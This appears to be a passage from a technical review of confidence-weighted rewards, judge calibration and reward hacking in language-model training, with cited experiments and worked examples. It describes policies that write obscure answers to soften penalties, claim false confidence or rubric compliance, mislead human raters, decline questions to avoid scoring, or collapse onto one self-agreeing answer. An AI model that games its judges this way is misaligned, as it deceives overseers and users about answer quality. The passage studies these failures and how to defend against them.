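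The spread between an ensemble's members was a poor guide to its error. The researchers trained a model on the full human dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared each ensemble's spread with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. Asking people to label the pairs with the largest spread worked no better than asking them to label random pairs.

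Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained members worked better, which supports this. The result is a bigger problem for pessimistic rewards, which rely on the spread of the members' predictions, than for confidence weighting, which can use the predicted probability for each pair.

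Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used an even less diverse design, in which three scoring layers share one language model. Taking the lowest of the three scores limited over-optimization about as well as using three separate reward models, with much less memory. The minimum was miscalibrated in the safe direction, since its most confident predictions were right more often than their confidence implied. A cautious rule can evidently help even when the uncertainty estimate behind it is crude. They suggest that the spread of the scores may be more useful on their open-ended questions than on summaries, but they didn't measure how well it tracked error, so the earlier finding stands.

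A single reward model's score is not a probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied the sigmoid function to one modern reward model's raw scores. The resulting values averaged 90%, but only 47% of the answers were right.

Rescaling an overseer's confidence scores can correct much of their miscalibration on familiar data. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 2.8% for a new reward model, but the researchers fitted the correction on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. The result is therefore little evidence of how well calibrated the model would be on kinds of answers it has not seen.

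### When the policy moves and the confidence does not

Developers usually measure calibration on outputs from the starting policy or from other models, but training then changes what the policy writes. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in its verdicts on the starting policy's answers and is right 90% of the time. Later in training, the answers are less familiar and closer in quality. The judge is still 90% confident but is right only 60% of the time.

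| | What the judge's 90% gives | What 60% accuracy justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2c − 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward gap at which a soft label stops | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Odds for the judge's pick in the best policy (λ = 1) | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The weight is four times too large. If all the verdicts have become equally less reliable, Adam cancels most of that excess. But if the judge is still 90% accurate on arithmetic, its arithmetic verdicts also have a weight of 0.8, and the less reliable verdicts have four times as much influence relative to them as they should. Training on soft labels goes wrong whether reliability has fallen for all the verdicts or only some.

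The judge's average confidence stays at 90% throughout, so monitoring it won't reveal a fall in accuracy. To detect one, the developer needs trusted labels for fresh outputs. With fifty labels, an accuracy of 60% could be measured with a standard error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to notice a fall from 90%. A fall to 80% would be hard to distinguish from sampling error with so few labels.

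This drift can happen even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge. Llama 2's answers, for example, became harder to tell apart as they improved. Exploitation would make the drift worse, because training would then favour outputs on which the judge is confidently wrong.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured drift during an actual training run in November. Their judge, which their company built, reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left it unchanged while it trained a small Qwen3 policy for 100 steps. On the policy's 25,600 training answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same base model's token probabilities. Its average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, so it was slightly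 too cautious but showed no sign of drifting.

That is encouraging, but the test was mild. It covered one short run in mathematics, and the policy's MATH-500 score rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%. Halving the calibration error didn't clearly improve the policy, since the less calibrated judge's policy reached 75.5% and the difference could be due to chance. GRPO depends mostly on how the judge ranks answers within each group, and in 57% of groups the answers were all correct or all wrong.

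A change in the problems hurt the judge's calibration more than 100 steps of training did. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. Its ranking score was still 0.89. The policy trained with this judge improved by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for one trained on the answer key, though this difference could be due to chance.

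### How to recalibrate

Recalibration compares the judge's confidence with a set of trusted labels and learns a correction. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each confidence by one number, T:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

For the judge that is 90% confident and 60% accurate, T is 2.20/0.41, or about 5.4. The same T lowers 99% confidence to 70% and leaves 50% unchanged. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can correct for a change in how often answers are right.

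*Isotonic regression* maps stated confidence to observed accuracy using a step function that never falls as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of verdicts at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence turn out right 65%, 60% and 75% of the time. The method merges the first two groups at 62.5% and sets the third to 75%. It can fit almost any pattern of overconfidence, but it needs more labels than temperature scaling and can give verdicts with different stated confidence the same score. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the verdicts, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

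*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests whether a correction learned on one task works on another. The table covers eight small judges and 448 transfers between eight kinds of task. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Labels | Calibration error | Harmful moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.393 | n/a |
| Temperature | 24 from the old task | 0.281 | 13% |
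| Platt | 24 from the old task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from the old task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | 0.257 | 12% |

Correcting the judges' confidence with 16 labels from the new task worked better than using 24 from the old one, and the simplest correction did best. But the judges started out so overconfident that there was a lot of room for improvement. The best correction lowered their average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. The correction therefore mostly moved overconfident answers closer to 50%.

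Good judges have less room for improvement, so adjusting their confidence using a small sample can make them worse. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV on roughly 30 to 65 labels per task. This improved log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, on one task and worsened it on two. The best temperatures made JEV more confident on one task and less confident on the others.

About 100 labels seems a more reasonable minimum. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was nearly as well calibrated with 100 labels as with many more. When they moved it from mathematics to code, 100 labelled code answers cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer should set some labels aside to check that the correction helps, and should reset any cutoff after correcting the scores. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling pushed so many scores below a fixed 50% cutoff that the share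 of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

Unlabelled outputs can't replace these labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks. The judge sees identical inputs on both, but answers are right a quarter of the time on one and three quarters on the other. Any single probability must therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

Nobody seems to have compared recalibration schedules, so how often to recalibrate is still a guess. One calibration lasted for 100 steps in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run and failed when the problems became harder, so it makes sense to check after a change in the data as well as at regular intervals. A 1,000-step run that needed 100 new labels every 100 steps would use 1,000 labels. That is cheap at a dollar per label, but much more expensive if each label takes a tenancy law expert an hour.

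Applying one correction to every kind of question can also hide differences in the judge's accuracy. If the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on arithmetic and 30% of the time on tenancy, with equal numbers of each, recalibration lowers its confidence in all of them to 60%. Every verdict then gets a weight of 0.2, when the arithmetic verdicts should get 0.8 and the tenancy verdicts should get a negative weight. Correcting each kind of question separately would fix this, but each kind would need its own labels.

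*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, June 2026) tested calibrated updates in a feedback loop. An agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, and an AI evaluator compared each result with a baseline. The paper compared updates based on wins and losses with calibrated updates proportional to 2c − 1. With the calibrated updates, strategies learned on one type of task carried over less to another, by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other.

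This evidence is only suggestive. The experiment had only five runs, which changed the strategies' weights rather than a model's parameters. The paper names the evaluator as GLM5.2 in some places and GPT-4o in others. The isotonic correction used just ten pairs, apparently scored by the evaluator itself, so it couldn't show whether the evaluator was right. The two update rules also change the weights by different amounts. For a strategy with an average weight of 1/11, a clear win adds about 0.007 under the first rule and 0.08 under the second. Liu didn't report whether the agent became better at its tasks.

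## Can the trained model exploit the overseer's confidence?

A judge's confidence can drift away from its accuracy even if nothing in training encourages this, and confidence weighting can encourage it. When the size of an update depends on how sure the judge is, the policy can gain by raising or lowering the judge's confidence without giving better answers. The policy doesn't have to intend this, because training makes any kind of answer that scores well more likely.

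### How a weight becomes part of the reward

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update makes the policy's answer y more likely in proportion to its reward r(y). With a confidence weight w(y), the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\big]$$

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. Only the product of the weight and the reward matters here. Multiplying each update by w(y) therefore trains the policy in exactly the same way as replacing the reward r(y) with w(y)r(y), and the policy learns to maximise that product.

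Suppose a judge gives 1 to a good answer and −1 to a bad one, and this reward is multiplied by a weight of 2c − 1, where c is the judge's confidence. A bad answer that the judge identifies with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.8. If the policy makes the same answer longer and vaguer, so that the judge is only 55% sure it is bad, the reward rises to −0.1 even though the answer is no better. For good answers the incentive is reversed, because a clear one gets 0.8 and an obscure one 0.1. So the weight encourages the policy to be clear when it can answer a question and obscure when it can't.

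| Answer | Judge's verdict | No weight | Weight of 2c − 1 | One weight of 0.5 for the prompt | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 90% sure it is good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 55% sure it is good | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| Bad and obscure | 55% sure it is bad | −1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Bad and clear | 90% sure it is bad | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

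Using the same weight for every answer to a prompt leaves their ranking unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by writing obscure answers. The developer has to set this weight without looking at the answers the policy writes during training.

The pessimistic reward in the last column is the judge's expected value for the answer minus twice its standard deviation. This makes the obscure bad answer score slightly worse than the clear one. A smaller deduction might not be enough. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation only once, the obscure answer scores −1.1 and the clear one −1.4, so the obscure answer still earns more reward. The deduction also applies to good answers that are unfamiliar to the judge. In the table, it puts them 1.5 below good familiar answers instead of 0.7, so the policy would learn to stick to answers that are familiar to the judge.

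A penalty of 0.1 for the obscure answer is fair only until training changes how often such answers are good. If the judge is calibrated at the start, 45% of the answers it rates this way are good, and their average value is −0.1. Training then produces more obscure bad answers, so the share of good ones falls and the judge's 55% is no longer accurate.

None of this can happen in DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because the policy doesn't write the answers that determine the weights. The incentive returns if the developer collects new pairs from the policy after each round of training.

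GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose the policy gets a problem wrong four times, and the rewards are −0.8 for each of three clear answers and −0.1 for an obscure one. GRPO gives the obscure answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get. On problems it can't solve, the policy would therefore be trained to write obscure answers as strongly as if they were right. Applying the confidence weight after GRPO computes the advantages removes this effect, because four rejected answers then have equal rewards and advantages of zero. A weaker incentive remains in groups with some right answers, because training pushes an obscure wrong answer down only an eighth as hard as a clear one.

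### A collapse caused by the weight

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, saw this kind of failure with a weight based on the policy's own confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using a checker that had the correct answers. A right answer received a reward of s and a wrong one −s, where s was the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gave to the tokens it wrote. This was meant to reward confident right answers the most and punish confident wrong ones the most.

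Without further limits, training collapsed after a few steps. The policy produced only wrong answers and gave them probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary training. To see how this can happen, suppose the policy writes seven answers to a hard problem. One is right but hesitant and gets a reward of 0.3, three are wrong and confident (−0.9 each), and three are wrong and hesitant (−0.1 each). The average reward is −0.39, so the hesitant wrong answers are above average and training makes them more likely. Together they exceed the average by 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the right answer, so training reinforces them more as a group.

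The researchers prevented the collapse by keeping the weight between 0.8 and 1. In the example, the right answer then earns 0.8, the wrong ones earn −0.9 or −0.8, and only the right answer scores above the average of −0.61. If all seven answers are wrong, a slightly less confident one can still score above the average, but the policy gains nothing by letting its confidence fall below 0.8.

With the limit in place, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on the MATH test, compared with 63.1% under ordinary GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, compared with 71.5%. The weight therefore raised accuracy by about one point when it could vary by only a fifth, but training collapsed when it could vary freely. An outside judge might slow the collapse, because a policy can change its own token probabilities much more easily than it can change a judge's confidence. But the checker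 was right throughout, so wrong verdicts can't explain the collapse.

### Making the judge surer

The policy can also gain by getting the overseer to approve its answers more confidently. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour answers that claim to be certain. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer in pairs from RewardBench. In one test they compared two copies of the same good answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the confident copy 2,884 times and the other 89 times. For copies of the same bad answer, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

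This bias reversed many of ArmoRM's rankings. ArmoRM picked the better answer in 92% of the original pairs, but in only 41% when the better answers had low confidence and the worse ones had high confidence. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias more weakly. Leng and colleagues also found that language models state high confidence more often after training on human preferences, as expected if the reward favours high confidence.

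They tested two fixes. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics, this cut a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 points compared with ordinary training and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The second removes the confidence line before scoring the answer, then adjusts the reward. If r̂ is the score without the line, Δ a running average of past scores and s the policy's stated confidence between 0 and 1, their formula simplifies to

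$$r - \Delta = 2s\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

The policy chooses this confidence weight itself, so it can avoid the penalty for a below-average answer by stating zero confidence. That does some good here, because it tells the user that the answer is doubtful. But the reward is linear in s, so the policy does best by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average answer and zero confidence when it doesn't. Unlike the Brier score, the formula gives the policy no incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 60%. Even so, both fixes reduced calibration error, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

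People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on a reward meant to imitate human approval. Thirty-five raters had three minutes for each question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes for each programming problem.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Rater error before | Rater error after |
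|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. On stories, training with the task's own reward model raised the share of wrong answers that raters approved from 41% to 65%. Raters were also more often highly confident when they approved wrong answers, so weighting by confidence would have given some of these mistaken approvals more influence.

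Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence ratings as probabilities. Their payment scheme gave raters a reason to overstate their confidence. On programming, a rater earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. Someone who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by choosing 75%. Raters had the same incentive before and after training, so the increase in reported confidence is still informative even though the levels are not.

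More seriously, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw so little of each story during training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking disappeared. When they truncated the stories again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the hacking didn't come back.

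Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about a well-built system. They are more informative about cases where the policy can't find the right answer and the overseer can't check it. Those are also the cases where a confidence weight rewards obscurity most.

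Newer work has found a similar problem with AI judges that apply rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy in training increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give those answers high scores. The researchers exposed this by regrading the answers with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. A developer could use the stricter prompt from the start, though the policy might then learn to write passages that are easy to quote.

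### Answers that get no score

The policy can also avoid a penalty by writing answers that the judge abstains from scoring, if the developer drops those answers from training. Suppose a judge scores answers by the share of their claims that the sources support. Three answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a fourth contains no claim that the judge can check. If the developer drops the fourth, training doesn't penalize it but makes the 0.5 answer less likely. An answer that would have scored 0.5 therefore does better without a score. If the developer instead counts missing scores as zero, training penalizes the fourth answer most.

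The rule for scoring unclear or missing answers can change a model's score a great deal. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compared two ways of scoring answers in which a program couldn't find a clear choice. On identical outputs, one model scored 74.1% when the program assigned the nearest option and 52.2% when it abstained. The rule made no difference for three models that always gave a clear letter. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), a Gemma model had the highest answer score of the models tested when missing answers were left out, and the lowest when they counted as zero. These results show that a scoring rule could be exploited, but they come from tests of finished models, so they don't show that a policy would learn to exploit it.

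*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) comes closer to answering this question, because it trained policies to write answers that stay faithful to their sources. A policy can earn a high faithfulness score by copying the sources, writing empty sentences or declining to answer. On the two datasets where the starting models made the most errors, Qwen models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty declined 44–76% of the questions, compared with at most 28% on the other datasets. Adding a penalty for copying led one Qwen model to decline 94–95% of the questions on those two datasets, and led the Llama models to shorten their answers to 56–89% of their original length.

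Some of the refusals may have been appropriate, since these were the hardest questions for the models. But the paper's own method, which gives credit only for sentences the policy writes itself, improved faithfulness while the models refused less often than before training and copied less. Improving faithfulness therefore did not require the extra refusals. The results are not evidence that any model aimed to avoid being judged, and reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour without such a goal.

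A judge's errors can teach refusal as well. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied judges that repeatedly reject right answers to the same kinds of question. Policies trained on one judge's pattern of rejections learned to refuse new questions whose answers the judge would also have rejected. The gap in refusal rates between those questions and others was about 32 percentage points larger than when the researchers scrambled the pattern. Scattered errors mostly didn't have this effect, which fits the earlier finding that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

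One reasonable rule treats a missing score differently depending on whether the answer or the judge caused it. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which evaluates answers about cultural norms, gives an answer zero if the judge extracts no claims from it, but excludes the answer if the judge repeatedly fails to return a usable verdict. In training, these exclusions would need monitoring, since a policy might learn to write text that makes the judge fail.

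### When the policy judges itself

The policy has the most control over confidence when the confidence is its own. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times, then gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The training therefore used no outside labels.

At first this worked well. Accuracy on unseen problems roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of the three training sets it matched the accuracy from training on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the policy's reward for agreeing with itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After the collapse, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.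 This earns the maximum reward because a policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after 846 steps of similar training on science problems, answered 0 to two questions, one about how much sugar to dissolve and one about the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning had reached the right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. All the attempts agreed on 0, so each earned full reward.

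The loop can go wrong even without such a trick. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer in 45% of its attempts and the right one in 40%. Training can then raise its certainty from 45% to nearly 100% while its accuracy falls from 40% to nearly zero. If the two percentages were swapped, the same training would make it almost always right.

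Rewards for certainty have a similar effect. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded three Qwen base models for confident token probabilities, using three measures of confidence. They proved under simplifying assumptions that rewarding any of the three makes the policy's output less varied. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 training steps, mostly because the models got better at following the required format, and then declined, in some cases below its starting level. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders, became rarer. A fourth model, already specialised in mathematics, kept improving.

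That exception fits what *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found across many such methods. The rewards all reinforced the answers the model already favored, so they helped only where its initial confidence matched its accuracy. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on a small set of problems avoided this collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. In a separate test, the model kept improving without the same collapse when the rewards came from checking solutions, which can be easier than finding them.

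*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a theory of when the loop becomes unstable. In its simulations, tasks influence one another through what they share, and uncertain models can collapse once there are enough linked tasks. Models that start out confident stay as they are. In 18 configurations with 16 runs each, no problem's answer changed, even when training lasted up to ten times longer, so accuracy remained at 80% and the models' errors were not corrected.

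Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse in language models. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority answers as labels with training on only the correct ones. Training on all of them led to a steady fall in label accuracy and then a sharp drop in performance, while performance stayed stable when the wrong ones were removed. The researchers needed the true answers to identify the wrong labels, so this result is a best case for any filter based on confidence.

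### Weights that the policy can't change

The most direct defence is to compute the weights before training and keep them fixed. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a system that also learns from its own answers. A frozen copy of the starting model answers each prompt several times, and the share of answers that agree determines the prompt's weight. This weight multiplies the prompt's whole loss, so GRPO's division doesn't cancel it.

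When the researchers kept updating the prompt weights during training, accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps, but when they froze the weights, it continued to improve. Without prompt weights, the policy learned slightly faster at first, but its accuracy became unstable and dropped sharply after 1,500 steps. This is the best available evidence that the policy should not be able to influence a confidence weight, though it comes from only one model and relies on the policy's agreement with itself rather than on an outside judge.

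Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 51.0% with the frozen weights and 47.7% without them, but nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark of science and mathematics questions, where it scored 80.9% and 63.8%. On the other five, it averaged 44.9% and 44.5%. The case for freezing the weights therefore rests more on stability than on accuracy.

*RESTRAIN* also penalised doubt. If fewer than 3 of the policy's 16 answers to a prompt agreed, training made all of them less likely. With the penalty set to zero, so such prompts were ignored, the average score was 41.7%. It was 51.0% with a penalty of 1, but only 39.1% with a penalty of 2. So penalising doubt can work much better than ignoring it, but a developer would need trusted labels to find the right penalty.

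Freezing the labels, like freezing the weights, helps. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the starting model's majority answers without updating them, training was much more stable than with updated labels and reached about the same accuracy. They also delayed reward hacking by training on the third of the problems where the model agreed with itself most often, which they could select without knowing the correct answers. But in Yu and colleagues' comparison, these two methods averaged only 43.1% and 42.8%, against 42.2% for updated majority labels.

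A frozen signal can still be wrong. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that training on a fixed copy of a judge's rejections taught as much refusal as training with the live judge. Replacing the judge with the untrained model's majority answers avoided those refusals. Frozen weights also become outdated, because a prompt that was doubtful at the start may have a clear answer once the policy has improved. A developer could occasionally recompute the weights with an outside judge, but each update again gives the policy some influence over them.

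### Floors, suspected harm and audits

If the weight has to depend on the answer, a minimum weight limits what the policy can gain. With a floor of 0.5, the obscure bad answer in the first example gets a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.1, so obscurity reduces the penalty by 0.3 instead of 0.7. *CONFCLIP* tested a floor of 0.8 on the policy's own confidence, but no one seems to have tested a floor on a judge's confidence. The floor of 0.1 that Wei and colleagues used for their self-grading model would still let a policy avoid most of a penalty. However, a high floor trains the policy almost as strongly on a verdict with 55% confidence as on one with 90%, which defeats much of the purpose of the weight.

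Developers could also apply the full penalty whenever the judge has any suspicion of serious harm. If a judge is 55% sure that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, the policy would lose 1 instead of 0.1. This proposal is so far only an argument, and its value depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful answer compared with discouraging a sound one. At 55% suspicion, a full penalty is worthwhile if missing the harmful answer is at least 0.8 times as bad. At 10% suspicion, it has to be at least nine times as bad. Applying full penalties to weak suspicions could teach the policy to refuse whole subjects. It would also help to decide from the prompt whether the rule applies, because the policy controls the wording of its answer and may be able to avoid suspicion too.

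The remaining defence is to check some answers against trusted labels, and several experiments support it. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their hardest training set, about 174 problems, as a labelled test set. Stopping training when accuracy on those problems peaked kept performance on the other test sets close to its best. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), a model rewarded only for its own certainty ended up with the highest certainty and the lowest accuracy of the models compared. A model trained with this reward and 100 labelled examples improved steadily and came close to one trained on all the labels.

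Some checks for this kind of exploitation need no labels. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a judge's score for one trained model fell only from 96.7% to 94.0% between two runs, although about two thirds of the model's answers in the second run weren't valid code. When the researchers gave the model 128 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if the judge approved any of them, the model scored 96.4%. Rejecting answers that didn't parse, which a simple program can detect, cut this to 66.5%. For tasks without such a test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the training judge's verdicts with those of three strong models from different families. This shows when the judge is misapplying the rubric, and a further comparison with judges that don't use the rubric can show when the rubric is at fault.

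An audit can also remove the incentive to write obscure answers, if its results are used in training. Suppose the developer sends one in ten of the doubtful answers to an expert, trains on the expert's verdict with ten times the usual weight, and leaves the other nine out of training. The average penalty for a bad answer is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as if the expert had checked every answer, so making the answer obscure doesn't reduce the penalty. The answers have to be chosen at random, or the policy could learn which ones won't be checked. The large weights make training noisier, as the correcting rule does, and the method works only if the expert can judge obscure answers correctly. No one seems to have tested it in this form.

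Audits should cover confident verdicts as well as doubtful ones. If a policy is learning to write obscure answers, the share of doubtful verdicts will probably rise, and the developer can see that without any labels. If it is learning to write answers that only sound right, the judge's confidence rises just as it would if the answers were improving, so the developer can't detect the problem from confidence alone.
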